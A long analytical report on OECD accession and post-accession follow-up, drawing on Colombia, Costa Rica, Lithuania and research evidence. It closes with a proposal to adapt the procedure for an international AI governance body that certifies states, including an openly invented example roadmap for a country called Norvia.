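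Lithuania took nine weeks to deposit its instrument of accession after being invited, while Costa Rica took a year. Costa Rica's Congress approved entry on 17 May 2021, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Congress green-lights OECD entry* (2021). The president promulgated the agreement that Friday, which left only the deposit at the French Embassy in San José (The Tico Times, *Official*, 2021). Costa Rica became a member on 25 May.

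Between invitation and entry, Indonesia could attend meetings of the Council and its standing committees but not take part in decisions. It would also keep paying accession charges. If ratification took unexpectedly long, the Council could call for a discussion and consider "whether further action is required". The roadmap does not specify what action it could take, or whether it could withdraw the invitation.

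Colombia became a member 23 months after it was invited to join. It had asked for extra time to implement some OECD instruments, and ten of the extended deadlines passed before it became a member.

### What becomes public

The accession agreement is public, so anyone can read the reservations and the list of reports the country must submit. Indonesia's roadmap does not require the Secretary-General's report or the formal opinions to be published.

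Outsiders sometimes learn what a committee's opinion contained from later reports. The Trade Committee's 2018 opinion on Colombia was confidential, but the OECD (2023) later listed what the committee had asked Colombia to report on. The list includes truck scrapping, spirits, copyright and the procedure for cutting the prices of patented medicines, all of which the US Trade Representative or Business at OECD had complained about before the decision. The United States could accept the opinion with some of its demands unmet probably in part because the committee had turned them into reporting duties.

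### Which reforms can wait

Indonesia must make essential reforms before entry, but in its formal opinion a committee may also recommend further steps, or ask to keep monitoring reforms Indonesia has already adopted. The committee can propose a timetable for reports on either. The roadmap does not define "essential", so each committee decides which reforms can wait until after entry.

Colombia asked for time to implement 22 legal instruments and Costa Rica for 33. Indonesia's roadmap has no general provision for such extensions. If the members apply the roadmap strictly, Indonesia will have to complete much of the work before joining that Costa Rica did after joining.

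In its Final Statement, Indonesia must also agree to three arrangements for the follow-up:

- **A high-level contact.** The commitments belong to many ministries, and the team that negotiated accession may break up once the country has joined. Costa Rica's ambassador to the OECD from 2022 to 2026, Soley Gutiérrez (2026), in *Informe de fin de gestión*, explains that a Costa Rican law gives this role to the trade ministry.
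- **Payment.** Indonesia will contribute to the cost of evaluating its reports, which gives it a small financial reason to finish.
- **Publication.** The Secretariat will publish a progress report every year.

According to the OECD, every country that joined through the process begun in 2007 had to report to specified committees after entry, and the agreements with Colombia, Costa Rica, Latvia and Lithuania already provided for public annual summaries. Indonesia's roadmap sets out this duty at the start of the accession process.

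### What the follow-up has found

Latvia finished its reporting in 2018, two years after it joined. The other three countries took longer.

| | Lithuania | Costa Rica | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | July 2018 | May 2021 | April 2020 |
| Committees that asked for formal reports | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Instruments accepted with extra time | 0 | 33 | 22 |
| Date of the summary used here | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
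| Committees that had finished | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Main items still open | 1 of 5 priority recommendations | 3 instruments | 5 instruments, a sixth awaiting publication of a rule, and recommendations from four committees |

#### Lithuania

Only the Corporate Governance Committee asked Lithuania for a report. It made five priority recommendations, all about state-owned companies, and had closed four by November 2022. The remaining one was to repeal a legal limit on how long the chief executive of a state-owned company can serve. The committee thought the limit weakened company boards, which should be able to decide whether to keep a chief executive.

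According to the OECD (2023), some Lithuanians objected that long-serving executives might resist change and that repeal could make nepotism easier, particularly in companies owned by municipalities. In April 2023, after a debate in parliament, the bill went back to the members who had proposed it. If Lithuania did not change the law, it would have to report again at the end of 2024.

#### Costa Rica

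By the end of 2024, the committees for competition, corporate governance, fisheries, the environment and public governance had all finished their post-accession reviews of Costa Rica. A year later, three instruments were still open, all past their deadlines, according to the OECD's *Resumen del avance de Costa Rica en el proceso de post-adhesión* (2025). One is a binding Decision on the data that authorities need before a new chemical goes on sale, which was due by the end of 2023. The other two are Recommendations on protecting financial consumers, one of which was due by the end of 2020.

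A committee can close a review before the country has done everything the committee asked. In 2019 the Corporate Governance Committee wanted Costa Rica's state-owned companies to adopt international accounting standards "without further delays". Costa Rica was due to report again in spring 2023, but a minister warned that this might be too soon, and the report arrived that December. By then the timetable for the state banks and insurer had slipped again, and some standards were not due to apply until January 2027. One port authority had met only 47% of the requirements in its 2022 accounts.

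The committee still ended the reporting in April 2024, citing "substantial progress" (see the Secretariat's assessment, OECD 2024). There had been real progress. In 2019, five of the ten state-owned companies outside finance had produced no audited accounts, but by 2022 six of the ten had a clean audit.

Costa Rica passed a law in 2019, before it joined, that was meant to give its competition authority a proper budget. The Competition Committee asked for adequate funding within a year of entry, but by June 2022 the government had still not allocated the money, and the committee was "extremely concerned", according to the OECD (2023).

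A reporting date can help get a rule finished. Costa Rica published its regulation on chemical accidents on 8 November 2024 and confirmed this to the chemicals committee in writing the same day. The committee could then close its review of that instrument.

#### Colombia

Colombia and the OECD began following up on Colombia's post-accession commitments in June 2020, with action plans lasting two to eight years, according to Directorio Legislativo's *Colombia Works on Post-OECD Access Commitments* (2020).

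| Committee | Reports it asked for | Position in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | At every meeting for two years | Finished in 2022 |
| Environment | By the end of 2018 or 2020, depending on the instrument | 3 of 11 instruments open |
| Chemicals | In 2021 | 2 instruments open; another awaiting publication of a rule |
| Public Governance | Every year for five years | Open; new laws needed on transparency and integrity |
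| Regulatory Policy | Within two years, and after five if needed | Open; public consultation not yet compulsory for every national body |
| Labour | Every year, plus Secretariat reports after two, four, six and eight years | Open |
| Fisheries | Within two years | Open; a bill and two decrees in preparation |

All three open environmental instruments had been due by the end of 2018. Colombia had extra time, until the end of 2019, for one instrument on transfer pricing and one on disaster insurance. The committees closed both in 2022. Some of that delay may have come from the reporting calendar, because Colombia had sent its transfer pricing report in May 2021.

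On trade, Colombia had to end its truck-scrapping rule by the end of 2018 and did so in June 2019. New registrations of heavy trucks rose from 963 in 2018 to 2,827 in 2019.

The Trade Committee also asked about how Colombia prepares regulations. In 2022 it concluded that Colombia had made enough progress and ended the reporting. That same year, the Regulatory Policy Committee, which covers the subject in more detail, found that much remained to be done. One committee's decision to end reporting is therefore weak evidence that the problem has been solved.

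The labour follow-up is the most thorough. Colombia has published a report every year since 2021, and the Secretariat has written three of its own, according to Miranda. For its latest report, the Secretariat consulted ministries, prosecutors, unions and employers. It gave the committee a confidential draft on 30 March 2026 (OECD's *Colombia Post Accession Reporting* (2026)), and the committee approved the report for publication on 10 April.

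The results on collective bargaining are mixed, according to the OECD's *Collective bargaining* (2026):

| What the committee asked for in 2018 | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules for bargaining across a whole industry | Introduced by decree in March 2026 |
| One bargaining team where a workplace has several unions | Compulsory in the public sector since 2024 |
| An end to collective pacts with non-union workers | Still legal; about 150 a year since 2017 |
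| Company agreements that cover all employees | Only where the union represents more than a third of the workforce |
| The right to strike for union federations | Not granted |
| Systematic data on bargaining | Electronic register not fully working |

The government's 2023 labour bill would have banned collective pacts and let federations call strikes, but the House of Representatives dropped those provisions. The government issued the new rules on industry-wide bargaining by decree, and a later government could probably reverse a decree more easily than a law.

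In the other labour areas, the OECD found that prosecutors were getting better results in cases of violence against trade unionists. Twelve were killed in 2025, more than in either of the previous two years but well below the 32 of 2018. The number of labour inspectors had fallen since 2022. In 2018 the committee had asked for an assessment of the compulsory conciliation stage in cases about union rights, and the Secretariat was still calling for it. The assessment needed only a study, so opposition in Congress cannot explain the delay.

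### Leverage over a member

Before entry, a committee can withhold an opinion the country needs to join. After entry, the committee can ask questions, publish the answers and ask for another report. Indonesia's roadmap does not provide for fines or loss of voting rights if a member reports late or does not complete a reform.

Unfinished commitments do not seem to damage a country's standing much either. In 2024 and 2025, Costa Rica's ambassador chaired the Executive Committee, which prepares the Council's discussions. The country also chaired the 2025 ministerial meeting while its work on chemicals and financial consumers was incomplete.

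Publicity puts some pressure on a government, but only if the government cares about the criticism. The pressure is greater when people inside the country can use the published findings. Colombian unions, for example, can now quote official OECD figures on collective pacts, and the Secretariat sent the draft of its 2026 report to union and business representatives for comment.

The Working Group on Bribery publishes blunter criticism than most committees, and it has struggled to keep Colombia engaged. In the OECD's *Colombia needs to urgently address serious deficiencies in its foreign bribery framework* (2025), the group was concerned that Colombia had "progressively disengaged" from its obligations under the anti-bribery convention. Colombia had penalised two companies for foreign bribery but had never tried to prosecute an individual. It also lacked proper protection for whistleblowers,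 which the Public Governance Committee had separately asked it to strengthen after entry. The group required an action plan by December 2026 and a full report a year later.

### Whether reforms should wait

The best argument for deferring reforms is that some take longer than a reasonable accession process. Costa Rica's state-owned companies needed several years to change their accounts, and keeping the country out until all of them had finished would have achieved little. Legislatures also have other business, and a parliament that passes dozens of laws in a hurry may pass bad ones. After entry, officials can work on the remaining reforms with colleagues from other members who have dealt with the same problems.

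The argument against this is that a government has less reason to act once it has joined. Colombia's record on collective pacts supports the union leaders who wanted to halt its accession, since the practice the committee wanted to end in 2018 was still legal eight years later.

Waiting might not have worked. An attempt to ban the pacts in 2017, when Colombia was still a candidate, also failed. But the committee did not make a ban a condition of its opinion, so Congress never had to choose between the pacts and OECD membership.

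The reforms that countries completed after joining, often late, were mostly technical and had a specific text to follow, such as the rules on transfer pricing and chemical accidents. Those that stalled tended to need money or a vote that powerful groups opposed. A committee deciding which reforms are essential should therefore consider both how much each one matters and who is likely to resist it after the country joins.

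## Whether the reviews change what states do

The follow-up reports on Colombia and Costa Rica record which reforms the two countries carried out, but not which they would have carried out anyway. The OECD says its accession process has grown more rigorous partly because of the "demonstrated value" of a thorough assessment in encouraging reform. The research evidence for that claim is strongest on the laws that candidates pass, thinner on whether governments enforce those laws, and weak on whether accession makes a country richer or better run.

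### Why reform during accession proves little by itself

A government that wants open markets may liberalise its economy and also apply to join the OECD. Both decisions then have the same cause, and the application does not explain the reforms. OECD members also prefer candidates that already seem likely to reform, which makes the effect of the reviews even harder to isolate.

A study can also underestimate how much the accession process changes a country, as the political scientist Christina Davis explains in *More than Just a Rich Country Club* (2016). If a country liberalises in order to join, it makes most of its changes before entry, so a study that compares the country just before and just after entry would miss them.

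Measuring the effect of accession requires knowing what the same country would have done without applying. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually compare the candidate with a similar country that stayed outside the process. Suppose a candidate's tax authority answers 50% of foreign requests on time when accession begins and 80% when it ends, while the comparison country goes from 50% to 70% over the same period. The candidate would probably have gained about 20 of its 30 percentage points anyway, and accession may explain the other 10. If the candidate was already improving faster than the comparison country before it applied, 10 points overstates the effect of accession.

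The order of events within one country can also help show whether a review led to a reform. A reform that a government had long refused, but made once entry depended on it, is much better evidence than one it had already promised voters. Chile's bribery laws are evidence of this kind because several years of ordinary peer review had failed to produce them.

### Who gets to join

Davis also studied which countries join the OECD, following 150 countries from 1961 to 2011, of which 33 joined. She estimated that allies of the United States joined at 2.3 times the rate of otherwise similar countries, and that doubling a country's income per head raised the rate almost fourfold. Openness to trade made no clear difference, even though the OECD asks its members to have open markets.

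More than half of those 33 entries date from the OECD's founding, before it had any accession reviews. Among the 15 countries that joined later, the link with American alliances is larger but less certain. Countries that had accepted Article 8 of the International Monetary Fund's rules, which commits them to allow payments for trade, joined at nearly 11 times the rate of others. Fifteen entries are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that many countries had begun to liberalise before they joined. Some may have done so because they hoped to join. Japan accepted Article 8 in the months before it joined, and some Japanese officials and commentators thought their government was hurrying because of the OECD.

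Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs* applies the argument to international organisations in general. According to the summary in *Who Joins the Club* (Davis 2025), membership depends less on technical qualifications than on alignment with powerful states, and states write flexible entry rules so that they can choose whom to admit.

Alignment and the 25 technical reviews can matter at different stages. Friendly relations help a country become a candidate and may win it some leniency, but the committees still decide which laws it has to change. Members therefore differ from non-members in their alliances as well as their laws, so a simple comparison of the two groups cannot separate the effect of the reviews from the effect of being close to the United States.

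Brazil shows how quickly a country's wish to join can change. In June 2016 Davis described it as a country that stayed out by choice, because its leaders wanted to speak for the developing world. A former finance minister had called membership "political suicide". Eleven months later, in May 2017, Brazil applied under a new president, without having transformed its laws. Anyone who studies Brazil's reforms since then has to separate the effect of the candidacy from the effect of having governments that wanted to join.

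### Laws adopted

The best evidence that accession changes laws comes from case studies. Davis examined Japan, Mexico, South Korea and the Czech Republic, using parliamentary records, press reports and interviews with Korean and OECD officials.

| Country and year of entry | Changes linked to accession | Other pressure for reform |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1964 | Agreed to phase out limits on the use of foreign ships | The government's growth plan; commitments to the International Monetary Fund |
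| Mexico, 1994 | Opened investment to companies from all countries; liberalised maritime services | The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) |
| Czech Republic, 1995 | Convertible currency; freer trade and investment | The move from communism to a market economy |
| South Korea, 1996 | Partly opened its financial sector; promised to reform its labour law | The president's globalisation programme |

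Japan's concession on shipping is hard to explain as something the government had planned anyway. Japanese officials thought the country's shipping industry was in crisis and resisted the change. They gave way when it became clear that refusing would delay accession.

European members objected to South Korea's restrictions on trade unions and its arrests of labour activists, although no OECD agreement listed labour law as a condition of entry. When the government was late with its proposals, the Council postponed its decision on membership. The members eventually accepted a letter from South Korea promising to bring its law into line with international labour standards. The threat of delay led South Korea to make this promise, but it had not yet changed the law when the members accepted the letter.

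Mexico is a weaker case, because NAFTA had already committed it to much of the same programme. But its new investment law went further than NAFTA required. OECD membership also offered the government another way to lock in its reforms if the US Congress rejected the trade agreement.

The Czech Republic's reforms are the hardest to attribute to the OECD, because the country was replacing its whole economic system. William Weingarten, an American official at the OECD at the time, recalled that the Czech Republic, Poland and Hungary "basically asked to be tutored". He acknowledged that members had bent the rules to let the three countries in.

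Officials often describe accession as a way to learn. Myoung Ho Shin, who helped negotiate South Korea's entry, told Davis that his government had presented membership to the public as an easy way to get information from advanced countries. Davis also cites Peter Carroll and Aynsley Kellow's interviews with member governments and OECD staff, all of whom emphasised policy learning. People who spend years in OECD meetings have a reason to value them, so these interviews are better evidence of what officials wanted from the OECD than of which policies they changed.

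Shin's account of the financial negotiations is more informative because it also shows the limits of the OECD's influence. After days of talks, the members agreed to South Korea's own plan for the order and pace of reform. According to a press report that Davis quotes, South Korea accepted 65% of the OECD's codes on financial liberalisation, while the average for members was 89%.

All four countries eventually joined, and all four had begun to liberalise, as Davis acknowledges. Her cases therefore cannot show how similar countries behaved outside the process. They are fairly strong evidence that accession changed the timing and content of particular reforms, including some that governments disliked, but much weaker evidence that it changed the general direction of a country's policy.

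### Laws enforced

A candidate can pass a law against bribery without any company changing its behaviour. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether tougher OECD monitoring affected what companies did. They studied foreign firms in Vietnam before and after 2010, when the Working Group on Bribery began a third phase of reviews. In this phase, the group looked more closely than before at whether governments punished their companies for paying bribes abroad.

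Companies rarely admit to bribery, and monitoring can make them less willing to discuss it. Among surveyed firms from countries in the anti-bribery convention, the share that refused to answer a direct question about unofficial payments rose from about 26% to 33% after the new phase began. A fall in admitted bribery could therefore have meant only that firms had become more careful about what they told researchers.

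Jensen and Malesky avoided this problem with a list experiment. They randomly divided the firms into two groups and asked how many of several steps each had taken to register in Vietnam. One group saw three harmless steps:

- following the procedures on a website;
- hiring a local law or consulting firm;
- looking for a local partner that was already registered.

The other group saw the same list plus a fourth step, paying an informal charge to speed things up. Each firm gave only a total, so nobody could tell whether it had paid a bribe. The average was 1.63 steps for the short list and 1.88 for the long one. The difference of 0.25 means that about 25% of firms had paid.

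| Firm's home country | Share paying bribes, registered before 2010 | Share paying bribes, registered from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| In the anti-bribery convention | 30% | 22% |
| Outside the convention | 21% | Nearly 27% |

After allowing for the firms' industries, size and other characteristics, Jensen and Malesky estimated that bribery by firms from convention countries had fallen by 19.3 percentage points relative to other firms. Only about 5 points of that was an actual fall among firms from convention countries. The other 14.4 points were a rise among firms from outside the convention, and the estimate assumes that bribery by convention-country firms would have risen by the same amount without the new reviews.

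The countries in the convention are mostly rich democracies, whose firms might behave differently for other reasons. Jensen and Malesky dealt with this partly by comparing changes in bribery rather than levels. They also compared firms from Japan and South Korea, which are in the convention, with firms from Taiwan and Singapore, which are not. All four are rich, export-oriented economies. Taiwan's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to bribery, because its dispute with China makes it hard for Taiwan to join international organisations. Bribery by the Japanese and South Korean firms fell by 21 points relative to the Taiwanese and Singaporean firms. These comparisons protect against the selection problem much better than a case study can.

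Enforcement at home seems to have mattered too. Firms whose governments had investigated or punished at least some foreign bribery reduced theirs by about 8 points, or 22.5 points relative to firms from outside the convention. Firms from countries with no enforcement bribed about as much as before. Jensen and Malesky conclude that fear of bad publicity kept bribery from rising, but only prosecution reduced it. This is plausible, but the estimate for countries without enforcement is imprecise, and the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

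The study has other limits. It measured only direct bribes, so a firm that paid a consultant, who then paid an official, could report only that it had hired a consultant. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from firms switching to intermediaries. The results for bribes to win government contracts are unclear because the survey had no questions about contracts before 2010.

The study's main limitation is that it does not test accession. Japan and South Korea were already OECD members when the third phase began, so their governments were not trying to gain membership. The result is therefore more relevant to reporting after entry. It suggests that monitoring can still change behaviour at that stage, at least where there is a binding agreement and a detailed public review.

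#### Bribery by competitors

The reviews may have caused part of the rise in bribery among firms from outside the convention. If a Japanese company stops paying bribes, a competitor from a country outside the convention may have more to gain by paying them. In that case, the 19.3 points would overstate the improvement, because Jensen and Malesky used that rise as their baseline.

Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) developed this explanation in a mathematical model and examined it with the Vietnamese data. In its summary of their work, the Duke Center for International Development describes the increase as large enough to offset the reduction.

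Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, looked for the same effect worldwide. They collected more than 1,000 cases of alleged cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. They counted only cases that someone outside the company's home country had discovered, so that a country with active prosecutors would not look more corrupt than one that ignored the problem.

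Where firms under the tougher reviews faced little competition from other firms, their recorded bribery almost disappeared. Where competition was most intense, other firms added nearly twice as many bribery cases as the reviewed firms cut. The data include only bribery that came to light, and much never does. But the results match the pattern in Vietnam, and they show why a change in one country's firms is not enough to judge a policy, since an official in Hanoi may receive as many bribes as before from different companies.

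The evidence on enforcement during accession is more limited. *Examining the Benefits of Brazil Joining the OECD* (Vieira, Lucena and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on OECD membership and cites a comparison of Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. The comparison found that countries with weaker institutions struggled more to carry out the required reforms and needed the head of government and the main ministries to lead the work. This fits what the committees found in Colombia and Costa Rica after entry, but it does not show how much joining improved those countries' enforcement of their laws.

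### Conditions improved

Economists have mostly tested the OECD's effect on broad outcomes such as trade and national income. These outcomes are only indirectly related to any single committee's work, and many other things affect them.

In a widely cited 2005 study, the economist Andrew Rose found that OECD membership increased trade between members by more than 50%, a larger effect than he found for the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main purpose is to reduce trade barriers. An effect this large is suspicious, because the OECD does not negotiate tariffs.

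*A Reassessment of the Impact of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (Stefanova, Bandarkar and Yotov, 2025) repeated the test with newer methods, using data on 170 industries in more than 200 countries from 1986 to 2019. Its model compares each pair of countries with itself over time, so lasting features such as distance or a shared language cannot produce the result. It also accounts for membership of the European Union (EU) and the WTO, other trade agreements and sanctions.

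They found no overall increase in trade among OECD members, but trade rose by about 27% in food and 21% in paper, and much more for some groups of countries. The largest increases were in transport, at 89% for the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, and 115% for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

Stefanova and colleagues measured the OECD's effect from the start of accession talks, which includes the reforms countries make in order to join. They suggest that accession improved the countries' institutions and reduced uncertainty for traders. In support, they cite a study by Plamen Nenov and others, which found that the four central European countries scored better on the World Bank's governance indicators after joining the OECD.

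The EU is an obvious alternative explanation. The four central European countries joined the OECD between 1995 and 2000 and the EU in 2004, and spent the years in between preparing for EU membership. The Baltic states were already in the EU when their OECD talks began, but the benefits of EU membership can take years to appear. The trade model includes whether a country is in the EU, but not how far it has adapted to EU law. Stefanova and colleagues expect similar gains for Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, but this is uncertain because those countries have been in the EU for more than a decade and may already have made many of the same changes.

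The evidence on income is no more encouraging for the OECD. Vieira and colleagues compared income per head in Chile and Mexico after accession with that of a "synthetic" version of each country, a weighted mix of countries that did not join but whose economies had previously followed a similar path. They found no significant difference for either country.

This method directly addresses what would have happened otherwise, but two countries are a very small sample. Mexico joined in the same year that NAFTA came into force and had a currency crisis soon after, so any effect of the OECD would be hard to detect. A better competition authority or safer chemicals would also not necessarily raise measured national income. The study gives governments good reason to doubt promises of rapid growth, but it does not show that the reforms were useless.

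Investors' reactions can be misleading too. In the 1990s, international banking rules let banks treat loans to OECD governments as risk-free, which made borrowing cheaper for Mexico and South Korea once they joined. Some of the money that came in was therefore a response to membership itself, whether or not the country had improved its policies. Regulators ended this treatment for the newer, less wealthy members in 2004.

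South Korea's experience also shows that conditions can get worse after a reform. The government opened the country to short-term foreign lending while keeping limits on long-term investment, and it did not supervise its banks properly. Foreign lenders withdrew their money in 1997, a year after the country joined, and South Korea needed a rescue from the International Monetary Fund. Davis does not blame the crisis on accession alone, but critics in South Korea thought the government had rushed its reforms in order to join. Indonesia's roadmap asks it to open to long-term investment before short-term lending.

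### The criticism that rich countries export their policies

Some critics object to accession even if it works. Vieira and colleagues describe a debate in Brazil in which opponents argue that common OECD standards would leave the government less room for its own industrial and development policies. The opponents also argue that large powers can use the process to extract concessions, and that a country may lose trade advantages it has as a developing country. They point out that China and India grew quickly without joining.

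Japan's history partly supports the first argument. To help the industries it favoured, the Japanese government had decided which companies could buy foreign technology, and accession put pressure on that system. But Japan also obtained reservations that let it keep restricting foreign investment in manufacturing. Today's candidates have less freedom to do this because the terms on reservations are stricter.

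Defenders of the process reply that nobody forces a country to apply. Brazil, for example, stayed out for years. Leaders who do apply often want the reforms themselves and use accession to get them passed. Kim Young-sam included OECD membership in his platform for South Korea's 1992 presidential election. Davis argues that South Koreans found it easier to accept reforms for the OECD than reforms demanded by the United States, and that Japan could not have asked for reforms directly because its relations with South Korea were tense.

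This reply is a good answer to the charge that the OECD imposes its policies on unwilling governments. It is less convincing for everyone else in the country, because a government can volunteer for reforms that mainly burden people who opposed them. South Korea's parliament approved membership by 159 votes to 101, after financial companies had lobbied against it and some members of the president's party had warned of a crisis like Mexico's.

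The reply also affects how to interpret the evidence on laws. If Kim already wanted to open the economy, the OECD did not change his mind, but the prospect of membership may still have persuaded parliament to pass measures it would otherwise have rejected. Accession can therefore make a difference even in a country whose leaders already want reform.

It can also constrain later governments. Byung-il Choi, a Korean economist whom Davis interviewed, argued during the 2008 financial crisis for temporary limits on short-term capital flows. He recalled that officials refused, and that their final reason was always the OECD commitments a different government had accepted twelve years earlier.

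## Adapting the procedure to an AI governance body

Nobody appears to have proposed the OECD's accession procedure as the model for an AI governance body, although political leaders are now calling for some kind of body. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models) and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Two months later UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

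### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the closest published design, an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or models. It would check whether a state had put international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. This check closely resembles the OECD's test of whether a candidate is willing and able to implement its legal instruments, but the proposal draws on aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

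In their example, each state would license frontier models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The state's regulator would deal with the companies, and the international organisation would review the regulator. The organisation's staff would therefore have less opportunity to learn a laboratory's technical secrets and pass them to a rival.

The incentive to take part is trade. Certified states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. Because a state could lose its certificate, it would face more pressure after entry than an OECD member does.

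Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually have to agree before they punish a state that breaks an agreement, but this rule would make punishment the default unless they agreed to withhold it. Such an agreement would be harder to start, however, and could collapse if a few large markets left.

Later proposals put more weight on inspection. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would begin by evaluating frontier models and try out data centre inspections only in its fifth phase. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty in which states verify one another's compliance. But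 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals like these depend on tools that are not ready, such as chips that reliably measure their own use.

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards and share technology with countries that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Someone would have to check whether a country was following those rules, and an admission review is one way to do that.

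### Standards to review against

Indonesia's self-assessment for the OECD covers 240 legal instruments. An AI body would start with only a handful, most of them voluntary.

| Existing text | Addressed to | Limits as a basis for review |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | Governments and AI actors | Not binding, and so general that a breach is hard to show |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States | Binding only on states that ratify it |
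| G7 code of conduct and reporting framework | Companies | Companies publish accounts of their own conduct |

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) lists 18 countries and the European Union as signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention. None had ratified it by August 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that international forums can let a state that refuses to legislate look as if it is governing AI. An AI governance body would make this harder if it reviewed each state's laws before letting it join.

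The biggest gap is in testing models. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, wrote in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that companies' tests of frontier models were voluntary and lacked standardised co-ordination. The tests also mostly looked for dangerous abilities, which is different from showing that a system is safe. In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, still listed a global framework for evaluating frontier models among the things governments should produce.

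A committee therefore can't yet judge candidates against an international standard for testing models, but it can ask whether anyone in the country has the legal right to test a model before release, whether companies must report serious incidents, and whether a regulator can stop a dangerous training run. Governments can write such rules before scientists agree on the best test, and the rules should remain useful when the tests change.

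Technical details belong in an annex that the committees can revise quickly. In August 2023 Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ computing operations as an example of when training a model might require a licence, and noted that the number would have to change. The following year the EU set the main threshold in its AI Act at 10²⁵, ten times as high. If the founders had put the lower number into a treaty, they would have needed every member's agreement to correct it.

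With these duties in writing, an AI body could readily adopt the OECD's practice of giving each candidate a roadmap. Before applying, a government could see what it would have to do, and other states would find it harder to add a new demand at the end. An AI body with a few dozen requirements could also publish the full list of required reforms at the start, which the OECD does not do.

### Committees

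The OECD needs about 25 committees because it covers subjects ranging from fisheries to pensions. An AI body could manage with five: model evaluation, incident reporting, compute oversight (who controls large numbers of AI chips), security, and legal powers. Fewer committees also mean fewer places where a single government can hold up a candidate.

The OECD's method of discussion would work here too. Officials who run an evaluation laboratory in their own country can tell when a candidate's account of its laboratory is implausible, and can help the candidate fix the laboratory. But an AI committee would also need people who can read test results and inspect a server room, and many of them work for the companies the candidate is supposed to regulate. Members could take advice from company experts but exclude them from decisions on any country where their employer does business.

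The Global Partnership on AI already has a small version of this requirement. Applicants must show that they can nominate people who know enough about AI to contribute, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. They must also adhere to the Recommendation on AI, show that they actively promote responsible AI, and pay €20,000 a year.

Most countries have no frontier developer and few large data centres, so making a small country build a national evaluation institute would be wasteful. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies directly for states that asked it to, while those states kept the power to punish the companies. A small country could then pass the evaluation review by giving the organisation legal access and promising to act on its findings.

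In a federal country, the legal powers committee would have to examine state laws as well as federal law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's global affairs chief Lehane (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois have advanced their own frontier safety legislation. The committee would also have to ask what happens when a laboratory moves to a state without such a law.

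### Evidence from companies and secret projects

An OECD committee can learn most of what it needs from ministries, but the important facts about AI are often held by private companies. A regulator may have full legal access to a laboratory and still depend on the laboratory's own description of its models. The reviewers therefore have to find out whether the regulator checks what companies tell it. They could pick three recent evaluations, ask for the regulator's working papers and see whether its staff had caught any mistakes.

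*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* compares countries on indicators such as whether they take part in joint evaluations or share their testing protocols. Researchers can collect much of this information from official websites, which makes it an easy first check, but they cannot tell from a membership list whether a test was any good. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) keeps a country's computing power and economic weight out of its policy score. An admission review should do the same, or large countries would find it easier to pass.

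Trager and colleagues point to the FATF as an example of assessing results, since it judges countries by 11 outcomes as well as by the laws they have passed. The research on foreign bribery supports looking at results, because bribery fell most clearly among firms whose own governments enforced the law.

Secret projects are harder to review. Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI, which excludes systems built under direct state authority for the military or intelligence services. They do so because governments would resist opening military projects to foreigners. But a country could then pass every review while its army trained the country's most dangerous model. Companies may also have unreleased models that are more capable than anything they sell.

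One partial answer is to count chips without checking what they are used for. Inspectors could compare a country's chip purchases with the chips in its registered data centres, and accept a declared total for each military site without going inside. They would know roughly how much computing power the army had, but not what it was training. This needs accounting and site visits rather than the unfinished technology that the treaty proposals rely on. It could still miss small clusters and smuggled chips.

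An AI body would need a right of inspection, which the OECD lacks, and would have to protect what it learned. The IAEA makes staff sign non-disclosure agreements, limits who can see intelligence from member states and punishes leaks. Some governments brief only its director general and a few others. Trager and colleagues expect such rules to help, but still expect leading states to withhold some information.

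### An invented roadmap

The country of Norvia and the following roadmap, deadlines and results are invented. Norvia has one frontier developer and several large data centres.

**Roadmap for the admission of Norvia (invented)**

1. Norvia assesses itself against the published standards within three months.
2. Five committees each apply two tests, one of Norvia's rules and one of its practice. They may visit any registered site.
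3. Each committee publishes its finding and the remedy for any failure, and keeps security details confidential.
4. Members decide within 12 months of the self-assessment.
5. Norvia must pass all ten tests to become a full member.

| Committee | Test of rules | Test of practice | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Developers must give the national evaluator access before release | The evaluator and a member's institute test the same model separately and get similar results | Pass |
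| Incident reporting | Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours | In an unannounced exercise, a report reaches the right official in time | Pass |
| Compute oversight | Large data centres must register and account for their chips | Inspectors' counts match purchase records to within 2% | Fail |
| Security | Developers must protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model | A hired team tries to copy a decoy file and does not succeed | Pass |
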